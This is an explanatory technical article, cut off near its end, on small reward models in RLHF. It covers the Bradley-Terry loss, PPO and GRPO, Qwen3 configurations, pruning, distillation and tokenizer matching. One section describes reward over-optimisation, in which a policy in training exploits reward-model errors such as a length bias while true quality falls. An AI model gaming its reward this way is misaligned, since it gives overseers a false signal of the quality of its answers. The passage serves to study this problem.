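# Small reward models built on the policy's architecture: what they save in RLHF and what they lose in learning preferences

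## How RLHF uses a reward model, and why its size is a choice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, using people's judgements of its answers. A training run produces far more answers than anyone could read, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a different output layer. Developers often use a much smaller model from the policy's own family, which saves computing power but may predict people's preferences less accurately.

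### From demonstrations to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, and the pipeline it describes became standard. The team began with GPT-3, a network that had learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

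Imitating written answers has limits. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ideal answers are expensive to write, and there is rarely a single correct response for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one, so the InstructGPT contractors also ranked between four and nine responses for each of some 33,000 prompts. Rankings are a cheap source of pairwise comparisons, because ranking four responses yields six and ranking nine yields 36.

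Those pairs trained the reward model. The last step, policy optimisation, used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. At this stage the reward model stands in for the contractors. If it has learned their preferences badly, the error remains until someone collects new comparisons and trains another reward model.

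### Turning comparisons into scores

A transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, converts text into a series of vectors, one for each token. In a language model, the output layer turns the final vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers give the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, a linear layer that multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and sums the results to produce a single number, the reward. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the head usually takes the vector at the last token, which the network computes from the prompt and the whole response.

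The head is tiny. Liu and colleagues list a vector of 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters (learned numbers), so its head needs only about 4,096 weights. The vector that the transformer produces must therefore already contain almost all the information that separates a good response from a bad one, which is why training adjusts the whole network, including the head.

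What should the scores mean? The standard answer is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden strength and treats each human choice as a noisy reading of the difference. If the reward model gives responses A and B to the same prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

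Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first form by $e^{r(x,A)}$ gives the second. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which people preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice:

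$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. The larger loss makes training adjust the scores more strongly, towards ranking B above A. Two equal scores, which give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, produce a loss of 0.69. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs from one prompt and processed them together. When they had instead shuffled the pairs into one dataset, a single pass overfit the reward model because each response appeared in several pairs.

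The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73 and the same loss. Both responses in a comparison also answer the same prompt, so the reward model could add ten points to every response to one prompt and none to the responses to another without changing the loss. A score of 1.2 on a cooking question and 0.2 on a legal one therefore does not show that the cooking answer is better. The zero point is also arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

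### Putting the scores to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the policy any further. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This takes two models, and whoever runs the policy has to generate N responses for every answer.

Selecting responses in this way changes which answers come out, and researchers measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that number over the new policy's responses, in units called nats. It is zero if nothing has changed, and a response that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3 nats to the average. For best-of-N, *Scaling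 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives about 1.8 nats and the best of 1,000 about 5.9, so even a very wide search stays fairly close to the starting policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights and can take it much further. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, works with four models. The policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. A frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, then computes how probable the same text would have been at the start, and PPO subtracts a penalty for drift:

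$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, which was 0.02 for InstructGPT. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

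The critic is PPO's fourth model. The reward model scores only the complete response, so its score doesn't show which of several hundred tokens were responsible for the result. The critic therefore predicts, at every token, the reward still to come. The advantage is the difference between how things turn out and what the critic predicted. PPO makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) clips the objective to keep each update small. With InstructGPT's setting, making a token with a positive advantage more likely stops improving the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before the update.

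The critic is an obvious thing to cut because it is a full language model that needs its own training and, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is typically as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and GRPO uses their average score as the expected reward. It subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.59, which gives advantages of about 1.2, 0.7, −0.5 and −1.4. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. The subtraction cancels any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt, much as the Bradley-Terry loss does.

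| Procedure | Changes the policy's weights | Reward model | Reference model | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the KL penalty | No |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the KL penalty | Yes |

Some developers leave out the KL penalty, and the reference model with it. Lambert notes that this has become common in training for reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer. But when the target is human preference, all three procedures need a reward model, and they all use it the same way, to turn text into a number. The formulas don't depend on how many layers or parameters the reward model has, so a developer can pair a policy with a reward model of any size.

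### Ranking accuracy and over-optimisation

The usual test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the highest score to the response people preferred. Random guessing gets 50% with two responses and 25% with four.

Reward models should not be expected to predict human preferences perfectly, because people disagree. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the contractors, the models matched the preferences of those contractors in 72.4% of comparisons and those of the remaining fifth in 69.6%. The rate of agreement between people is not necessarily a ceiling, because a model that always predicted the majority view would agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other. Still, useful reward models make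 many errors by this measure, and a difference of a few percentage points between a large and a small model can be a sizeable part of the gap between chance and human agreement.

Accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't measure what happens once a policy trains against the reward model's scores, when training tends to find responses that the model overrates. For example, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their 6.7B model (6.7 billion parameters) did so only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose the edited version 76.4% of the time. A bias towards length lowers accuracy somewhat on a test set, but a policy in training can exploit it in every response it writes.

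Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in much the same way, and Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed it with an early reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries according to their labellers, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. The strength of the effect depends partly on the reward model's size.

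### InstructGPT's 6B reward model

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, all using the same 6B reward model and a 6B critic initialized from the reward model's weights. The largest policy was thus about 29 times the size of the reward model, while the smallest was about a fifth of its size.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" explains in an appendix why it used a 6B reward model instead of a 175B one. The 175B model had the potential to reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic. Running a reward model and a critic of that size would also have greatly increased the computing power that PPO needed. The 6B models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally strong policies. Using the same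 reward model for every policy also made it easier to see the effect of the policy's size.

Not all of these reasons still apply. The concern about instability was largely about the critic, which GRPO doesn't use. The argument about computing power still holds, because any reward model has to process every response it scores. The finding that smaller reward models produced equally strong policies matters most to anyone copying the choice, but it has the weakest support. It rests on a remark about preliminary experiments with one family of models and one set of labels.

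Other teams have chosen differently. Stiennon and colleagues, in their summarisation work two years earlier, kept the policy, reward model and critic at the same size. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses a reward model the same size as the policy, with policies between 1B and 3B. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried reward models from 7B to 72B on a single 7B policy. The choice may also depend on the policy's size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that generate their judgements as text. It recommends examining the capacity of judge and policy together, after an experiment in which the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline earliest.

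A developer who wants to train a large policy with a small reward model therefore needs to know whether the small model ranks responses nearly as well as a large one would. The developer also needs to know whether its scores remain reliable during training, when the policy can learn to exploit any error in them.

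## Building the small model: the configuration and the source of its weights

Building a small reward model from the policy's family requires choosing a configuration and a source for the weights. The configuration sets the network's size and shape, while the weights hold everything it has learned about language before it is trained on comparisons.

### The configuration fields

Most open-weight language models follow the design of Meta's Llama. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, and an embedding table maps each number to a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately.

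A short list of numbers describes all of this. Here are the published values for two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025.

| Field | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, $L$ | 28 | 36 | Any whole number |
| Hidden width, $d$ | 1,024 | 4,096 | A multiple of $h$, unless the configuration sets $a$ separately |
| Query heads, $h$ | 16 | 32 | A multiple of $k$ |
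| Key-value heads, $k$ | 8 | 8 | Must divide $h$ |
| Head width, $a$ | 128 | 128 | Even |
| Feed-forward width, $f$ | 3,072 | 12,288 | Any whole number |
| Vocabulary, $V$ | 151,936 | 151,936 | At least the number of tokens in the tokenizer |

The hidden width $d$ is the length of the vector that represents a token between layers. Each attention head computes a query for the current token and compares it with the keys of the tokens before it. The head copies more of an earlier token's value when its key matches the query better. Several query heads can share one set of keys and values, so the number of query heads $h$ must be a multiple of the number of key-value heads $k$. The feed-forward block expands the token's vector from $d$ entries to $f$ and compresses it back to $d$.

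Many older configurations leave out the head width, and the code computes it as $d/h$, so the hidden width must divide evenly among the heads. Qwen3 configurations set the head width directly, and the 16 heads of Qwen3-0.6B have 2,048 entries in total, twice the model's hidden width. The head width must be even because these models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of entries. Widths that are multiples of 64 or 128 usually run faster on the hardware, and a developer who splits the attention heads across several GPUs needs a number of heads that divides evenly among them.

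The vocabulary size is the only field that a developer can't shrink while keeping the policy's tokenizer. Each token number selects a row of the embedding table, so the table needs a row for every number the tokenizer can produce, though extra rows do no harm. With pretrained weights, the numbering matters too, because row 500 holds what the network learned about token 500, and a different tokenizer would assign that number to another piece of text.

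### Counting the parameters

In each layer, the query matrix has $d \times ha$ entries, the key and value matrices have $d \times ka$ each, and the matrix that combines the heads' output has $ha \times d$. The feed-forward block has three matrices of $d \times f$ entries, two that expand the vector and one that compresses it. The total is therefore

$$N \approx Vd + L\,\big[\,2da(h+k) + 3df\,\big].$$

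This leaves out the scalar head, which has only $d$ weights, and some even smaller terms.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 156M | 622M |
| Attention, per layer | 6.3M | 41.9M |
| Feed-forward block, per layer | 9.4M | 151.0M |
| All layers | 440M | 6,946M |
| Total as a reward model | 596M | 7,568M |
| Embedding table's share | 26% | 8% |

Qwen3-8B has about 8.2 billion parameters as a language model. Of these, 622 million are in its output layer, a second $V \times d$ table that the reward model replaces with a scalar head. Qwen3-0.6B uses the same table for input and output, so converting it into a reward model saves no parameters.

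The embedding table takes up a larger share of the small model because it shrinks more slowly than the layers. If a developer reduces all the widths by the same factor, the number of parameters in each layer falls with the square of that factor, but the table shrinks only in proportion to it. With the Qwen3 vocabulary, a network with four layers, a hidden width of 256, a feed-forward width of 768, and four query heads and two key-value heads of width 64 would have 42 million parameters, 39 million of them in the embedding table. The layers that process the text would have only 3 million, and reward models with a few million parameters have ranked responses at close to chance.

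Removing layers also leaves the input and output tables at full size, which limits how much the model can shrink. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, cut a network with the configuration of Llama-3.1-8B from 32 layers to two. That removed about 94% of the layers but left 1.5 billion of the 8 billion parameters, roughly 70% of them in the input and output tables.

### A configuration contains no knowledge

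The Python library Transformers, from the company Hugging Face, can build a reward model from a configuration or load one from a checkpoint, a file of trained weights. The two calls look almost the same:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification, Qwen3Config

# Shapes only: every weight is random
config = Qwen3Config(
    vocab_size=151936, hidden_size=1024, num_hidden_layers=28,
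    num_attention_heads=16, num_key_value_heads=8, head_dim=128,
    intermediate_size=3072, num_labels=1)
blank = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_config(config)

# Same shapes, filled with pretrained weights; only the scalar head is random
sibling = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B", num_labels=1)
```

Setting `num_labels=1` gives each model a scalar head. Before training on batches, the developer must also set the padding token's ID, because the head uses the vector of the last token that isn't padding. Both models accept the policy's tokens and return a score, but neither ranks responses much better than chance at first, because their scalar heads are random. Unlike the first model, the second already turns a response into a vector that reflects its grammar, topic and some of its factual content, so training mainly has to find which of those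 features people prefer.

Copying the policy's configuration with smaller numbers therefore transfers none of the policy's ability. The developer also can't load the policy's weights into the smaller matrices, because a matrix with 4,096 columns doesn't fit into one with 1,024. The weights do load if the developer reduces only the number of layers. If the developer loads Qwen3-8B with `num_hidden_layers=28`, the library loads the first 28 layers and ignores the other eight, which produces a crude pruned copy.

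### Random weights

The simplest source of weights is random initialization. The developer writes a configuration, draws the weights at random and trains the network on comparisons, without pretraining. No published study appears to have compared this with starting from pretrained weights for a language reward model, probably because few people expect it to work. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) states as a given that reward models always need a pretrained language model as a base, because judging responses requires broad language ability.

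A rough calculation supports them. The label on a comparison has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) trained reward models on 26 million comparisons, a very large set for the field, whose labels hold at most about three megabytes of information. A network with 596 million random weights would have to learn English, arithmetic and human taste from that. Pretraining gives a much richer signal because every token is a target.

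The closest experiment comes from video games. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) trained reward models to predict preferences about a game-playing agent's behaviour. One version took its input from the agent's own trained transformer and another from a random linear projection. The version with trained features was more accurate at every number of comparisons tested, and results with random projections varied widely between runs. This is suggestive, but a random projection is a weaker baseline than a full transformer trained from scratch, and game recordings aren't text.

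The choice of pretrained model also matters. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same small preference dataset for every reward model and varied only the pretrained model, which changed performance substantially. If this choice has such a large effect, skipping pretraining probably does too. Some developers also add a pretraining stage designed for reward modelling, as in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025).

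A developer could first pretrain the randomly initialized network on ordinary text, but that means making a new small language model, and a good one takes a lot of training. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens.

### A smaller pretrained sibling

If the policy's family already includes a small model, the developer can skip pretraining and do only the reward training. The developer downloads the checkpoint, replaces the output layer with a scalar head and trains the whole network on comparisons.

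This route has the most direct evidence. Liu, Zeng and colleagues built reward models from Qwen3 siblings of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters and trained them all on the same 26 million comparisons with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The smallest averaged 70.9 across seven reward model benchmarks and the largest 79.3. So a 0.6B sibling can learn a good deal about preferences, although this one had far more data than most developers will collect.

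Model families often include several checkpoints at each size, such as a base model with only pretraining and a version trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version isn't necessarily the better starting point. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* reports that some post-training steps helped and others hurt, and that RLHF and similar preference training lowered the reward models' scores on reasoning comparisons. The finding comes from a small preference dataset, and a larger one might reduce the effect. Trying two or three checkpoints takes little compute at this size.

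The developer is limited to the sizes the family offers, and a company that trained its policy privately may have no sibling model.

### A pruned copy of the large model

Pruning makes a small model by cutting parts out of a large one. Depth pruning removes whole layers, while width pruning makes layers narrower by removing entries from the hidden vectors or the feed-forward blocks. After either kind of pruning, the developer usually retrains the network on ordinary text before adding a scalar head and training on comparisons.

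Depth pruning is the easier of the two, since the result is a shorter model with the same block design. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) introduced an early method, LayerDrop, in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*. It prepares the network for pruning by skipping each layer at random during training, so that the network doesn't depend on any particular one. If each of $N$ layers has a probability $p$ of being skipped, an average of $N(1-p)$ remain active, so the matching rate for a final model with $r$ layers is $p = 1 - r/N$. For example, the rate for cutting 36 layers to 18 is 0.5. In practice, Fan and colleagues used 0.2 for all their experiments and recommended 0.5 for very small final models.

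After training, they removed every other layer with no further tuning. More elaborate ways of choosing the layers gave only marginal gains. On language modelling, translation and summarisation, the shortened networks did better than small ones trained from scratch. But the large model has to be trained with LayerDrop first. The same cuts worked badly on a network trained without it, which is what most developers who start from a finished policy have.

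The obvious way to choose which layers to cut from an ordinary model is to remove each one in turn, measure the damage, and discard the layers that matter least. Researchers usually measure damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

A layer's importance depends on which other layers remain. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which layers 27 and 10 did the least damage when removed individually, yet removing layers 10 and 11 together did slightly less damage than removing 27 and 10. The choice of layers made a trivial difference when two were removed, but a large one when 12 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers were removed without retraining. One method of choosing those 12 layers produced a perplexity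 of 127 on a standard test text, while two others produced more than 15,000.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, settled the question for small cuts with an exhaustive search. They divided each of four models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B) into groups of two neighbouring layers, then removed every combination of up to six groups, or up to four for the largest model. Together with a finer search of single layers in Qwen3-1.7B, this produced about 53,000 pruned models. They tested each one before and after a repair.

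The repair takes no training in the usual sense. Su and colleagues ran some text through the intact model and recorded the vectors entering and leaving the layers missing from the small model. They used least squares to find the matrix that best reproduces those layers' effect, and merged it into the last layer before the gap. The repair does not change the small model's size.

Without the repair, removing two nearby layers did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, so it was best to spread the cuts out. This fits the success of LayerDrop's every-other-layer rule. With four or more groups removed, the best set always consisted of two or three separate stretches, and the best single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than that set. With the repair, the best choice became a single block, sometimes with one more stretch elsewhere, because one matrix can make up for much of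 what a continuous stretch did.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed show how much the order of decisions matters:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Intact | 13.7 |
| Best layers to remove without repair, unrepaired | 84.2 |
| The same layers removed, then repaired | 44.1 |
| Best layers to remove with repair, repaired | 35.1 |

Choosing the layers before considering the repair would make perplexity 26% higher than necessary. Across the four models, this increase ranged from 5% to 33%. The earlier *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) similarly recommends briefly retraining the candidate pruned models before choosing among them, because their ranking is otherwise unstable.

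Su and colleagues also found that brief fine-tuning on ordinary text shrank the gap between their method of choosing layers and an existing one to 1% or 2% on Qwen3-1.7B, though the gap was still 16% to 30% on Llama. Since a reward model is trained on comparisons anyway, the choice of layers may matter less than the raw perplexities suggest.

On Llama and Qwen3-14B, the layers that seemed most expendable by perplexity were essential for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Removing them left scores of 24% to 28%, about the level of guessing, while removing a deeper block of the same size left scores of 67% and 68%. A developer pruning a policy into a reward model should probably choose which layers to remove by measuring ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons, because the pruned model could keep low perplexity and still lose the knowledge needed to spot a wrong answer.

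### How much retraining a pruned model needs

A repair matrix takes almost no compute, but even the best result in the table above has more than twice the intact model's perplexity. Closing that gap takes retraining, which at some point requires as much compute as training from scratch. Xu and colleagues looked for that point. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B configuration on 200 billion tokens, cut it to roughly 4.5B parameters in several ways and retrained each version on 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained networks of the same shapes from random weights, on either 50 billion tokens or the full 250 billion. The figures are average accuracies on eight tests of language understanding and reasoning.

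| How the model was cut | Pruned, then 50B tokens | Random, 50B tokens | Random, 250B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer layers (Minitron depth) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Narrower layers (Minitron width) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Narrower attention and feed-forward blocks (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Learned choice of parts (Sheared LLaMA) | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |

With equal retraining, the pruned models scored 4 to 9 points higher than the randomly initialized networks. When the random networks were trained on all 250 billion tokens, they beat two of the four pruned models and came close to the other two. The first comparison is the relevant one for a developer who already has the large policy, because the training on 200 billion tokens is already done.

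Width pruning did better than depth pruning here, and *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) found the same when cutting Llama 3.1 8B to 4B and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. Depth pruning is better for speed.

The benefit shrinks as more of the model is removed, and Xu and colleagues found that it had nearly disappeared once they removed about 81%. Reducing Qwen3-8B to the size of Qwen3-0.6B would mean removing about 92%. Similarly, in *DRPruning* (2024), starting from a 13B parent instead of a smaller one lowered average test results by 1.47 points, even though the larger parent was presumably more capable. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* accordingly recommends pruning the available model closest to the target size.

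Pruning can still take far less compute than fully training a small model from scratch. According to *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), a 1.3B model pruned from Llama 2 and trained on about 50 billion further tokens performed about as well as TinyLlama, a 1.1B model trained on 3 trillion. The two models differ in other ways besides their starting weights, so the 60-to-1 ratio of training tokens is only a rough guide to the savings. Developers can also download TinyLlama for free, so pruning makes most sense when the policy's family has no model near the size they want.

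No published study appears to have pruned a policy into a reward model and measured how well it ranks responses. All the results above concern predicting text or answering test questions, and pruning might harm a network's ability to judge tone or honesty more or less than it harms those abilities.

### A sibling distilled from the large model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict the single token that came next in the text, while distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities also indicate which other continuations were plausible. Matching them entry by entry requires the two models to share a vocabulary, so distillation is most convenient between models in the same family.

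Developers often combine distillation with pruning. Meta did this for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, lightweight text models for phones and other small devices (Meta, 2024). The model card, as NVIDIA reproduces it, describes pruning followed by distillation to recover performance, with the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as token-level targets. Training used up to 9 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times the 94 billion in the 4B project. Few developers would train a reward model on that much data, but anyone using a Llama policy can download the result and use it like any other small model in the family.

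These two models are also the closest thing to a test of pruning and distillation in reward modelling, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained both on the same comparisons as their Qwen3 models.

| Pretrained model | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 |

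The Llama 3.2 models score about as well as the Qwen3 results would predict for their sizes, so pruning and distillation evidently don't ruin a model for this purpose. It is harder to tell whether they do any harm. Going from Llama's 8B to its 3B loses 8.7 points, while going from Qwen3's 8B to its 4B loses only 1.5. Pruning may have removed something useful for judging responses, or Llama-3.1-8B may be an unusually good starting point for these benchmarks. The comparison also isn't clean, because Alibaba used larger models to teach its smaller Qwen3 models during post-training. A proper test would take a pruned copy of one large model, a distilled copy of it and an independently pretrained model, all of equal size, and train them on the same preference comparisons.

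## What matching the policy provides, and what it does not

A reward model can match its policy in tokenizer, architecture or lineage. Models with the same tokenizer split text into the same tokens and number them the same way. Models with the same architecture share a block design, though one may have fewer or narrower layers. Models with the same lineage have weights that descend from the same pretrained and post-trained checkpoints. A small reward model often matches its policy in tokenizer and architecture but not in lineage.

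| Reward model | Tokenizer | Architecture | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own checkpoint with a scalar head | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pruned copy of the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the missing parts and any retraining |
| A smaller sibling with its own pretraining | Usually | Usually | No shared weights, but often similar training data |
| A shrunken configuration with random weights | Yes | Yes | No |
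| Another team's post-trained version of the policy's base model | Usually | Yes | Pretraining only |

### Tokenizer match

The policy outputs a list of token IDs. If the reward model uses the same tokenizer, the training software can pass it that list unchanged. If the reward model used a different tokenizer, the same IDs would stand for different text. It would still return a score as long as its embedding table had a row for every ID, so a developer might not notice the mistake.

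When the policy and reward model use different tokenizers, the software must decode the response into text and encode it again for the reward model. *Config Explanation*, a page in the documentation for the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, describes a setting called `return_raw_input_ids` that developers should turn on in this case. Another page describes a setting that is required when the chat templates differ. A chat template is the pattern of markers that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and two models with the same tokenizer can use different templates.

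Re-encoding works well when the reward model gives one score per response, because the score applies to the whole text however a tokenizer splits it. Best-of-N and GRPO need only that score, but PPO's critic must make a prediction at every token the policy wrote. Suppose the policy writes "unbelievable" as `un`, `believ` and `able`, while the critic's tokenizer splits it into `unbel` and `ievable`. The critic then has no prediction for the point after "un", so PPO lacks a proper value for computing that token's advantage. A developer could estimate the missing values from their neighbours, but starting the critic from a model with the policy's tokenizer is much simpler. InstructGPT's method of starting the critic from the reward model therefore works best when the reward model shares that tokenizer.

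Even with a shared tokenizer, decoding a response to text and re-encoding it can change the tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that several token sequences can decode to the same string. A policy might generate "hello" as `he` and `llo`, for example, while the tokenizer encodes the word as a single token. If the software re-encodes the text before computing the policy's update, it trains the policy on a token the policy never sampled. The article describes this problem in agents that call tools, where it causes occasional jumps in the loss and can eventually crash the run. Its solution is to store the sampled tokens and never re-encode them. A reward model with the policy's tokenizer can use those stored tokens directly.

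Chat templates can differ even within a model family. Hugging Face tested 19 model versions to see whether adding a tool's result to a conversation left the earlier tokens unchanged. Only the original Qwen3 failed. Its template puts an empty reasoning block in the last assistant turn and drops it once another message follows. The later Qwen3 Instruct release passed. A developer who pairs a policy and a reward model from different releases should compare the templates as well as the tokenizers.

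### Architecture match

Sharing an architecture mostly saves engineering work. The developer can run both models with the same code and the same kernels (the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as attention), and can split each layer's matrices across GPUs in the same way.

Some settings still depend on model size, such as the number of GPUs that can share a layer's attention heads. In Meta's OPT family, *μ-MoE* (2025) lists 32 heads for OPT-6.7B and 12 for OPT-125M, so splitting each layer across eight GPUs works for the larger model but not the smaller one. This matters little in practice because a 125M model easily fits on one GPU.

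None of these benefits helps a reward model score responses more accurately, since a network with random weights gets them too if its block design matches the policy's.

A shared family name doesn't guarantee a shared block design either. OPT-350M is a useful case because Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat software used it as the reward model for much larger OPT policies. *OPT* (2022), the paper that introduced the family, describes models from 125M to 175B parameters whose design largely follows GPT-3. The list in *μ-MoE* gives OPT-350M 24 layers, 16 heads and a hidden width of 1,024, which all look normal for its size. But the OPT code in vLLM, a program for running language models, treats it differently from its siblings:

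| | OPT-350M | Other OPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | After the attention and feed-forward blocks | Before each block |
| Extra normalisation after the last layer | No | Yes |
| Token embeddings | 512 entries, expanded to 1,024 for the layers and compressed to 512 at the end | Same width as the hidden vectors |

Layer normalisation rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard average and spread. Each block adds its output to a running total that passes through the network. Most OPT models normalise only the copy of this total used as input to each block, whereas OPT-350M normalises the total itself. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) notes OPT-350M's unusual placement and puts the normalisation before attention at every model size in its experiments.

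Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json* turns off normalisation before the blocks and sets the embedding width to 512, whereas the defaults in the Hugging Face documentation are to normalise first and make embeddings as wide as the hidden vectors. A developer building a reward model who copied only the layer, head and width numbers would therefore get an embedding table with 1,024 columns, which the published weights wouldn't fit. The vLLM code also compresses the model's final vectors to 512 entries before returning them, so a scalar head for 1,024 entries wouldn't fit either.

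OPT-350M therefore has the family's tokenizer and can run on the same code, but its block design differs. No published study appears to have tested whether this difference makes it a worse reward model than a conventional OPT model of the same size would be.

### Lineage match

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of lineage. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also trained policies with some of the reward models to test whether benchmark scores predict PPO results.

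The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model by supervised fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, all 8B. They used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because a different one would have been complicated to implement. The prompts came from Tulu 3's preference data, and the KL penalty had a strength of 0.05. They measured each policy by its best checkpoint's average score on nine tasks.

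The policy started at 54.1, while Tulu 3 8B DPO scored 60.3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

The reward models differed in their starting checkpoints and in the comparisons they learned from. Some used Tulu 3's preference data, some a collection called Skywork, and some both. The last column below gives the results of best-of-16 sampling with the untrained policy. Those results are from a different set of tasks, so they aren't comparable with the scores after PPO.

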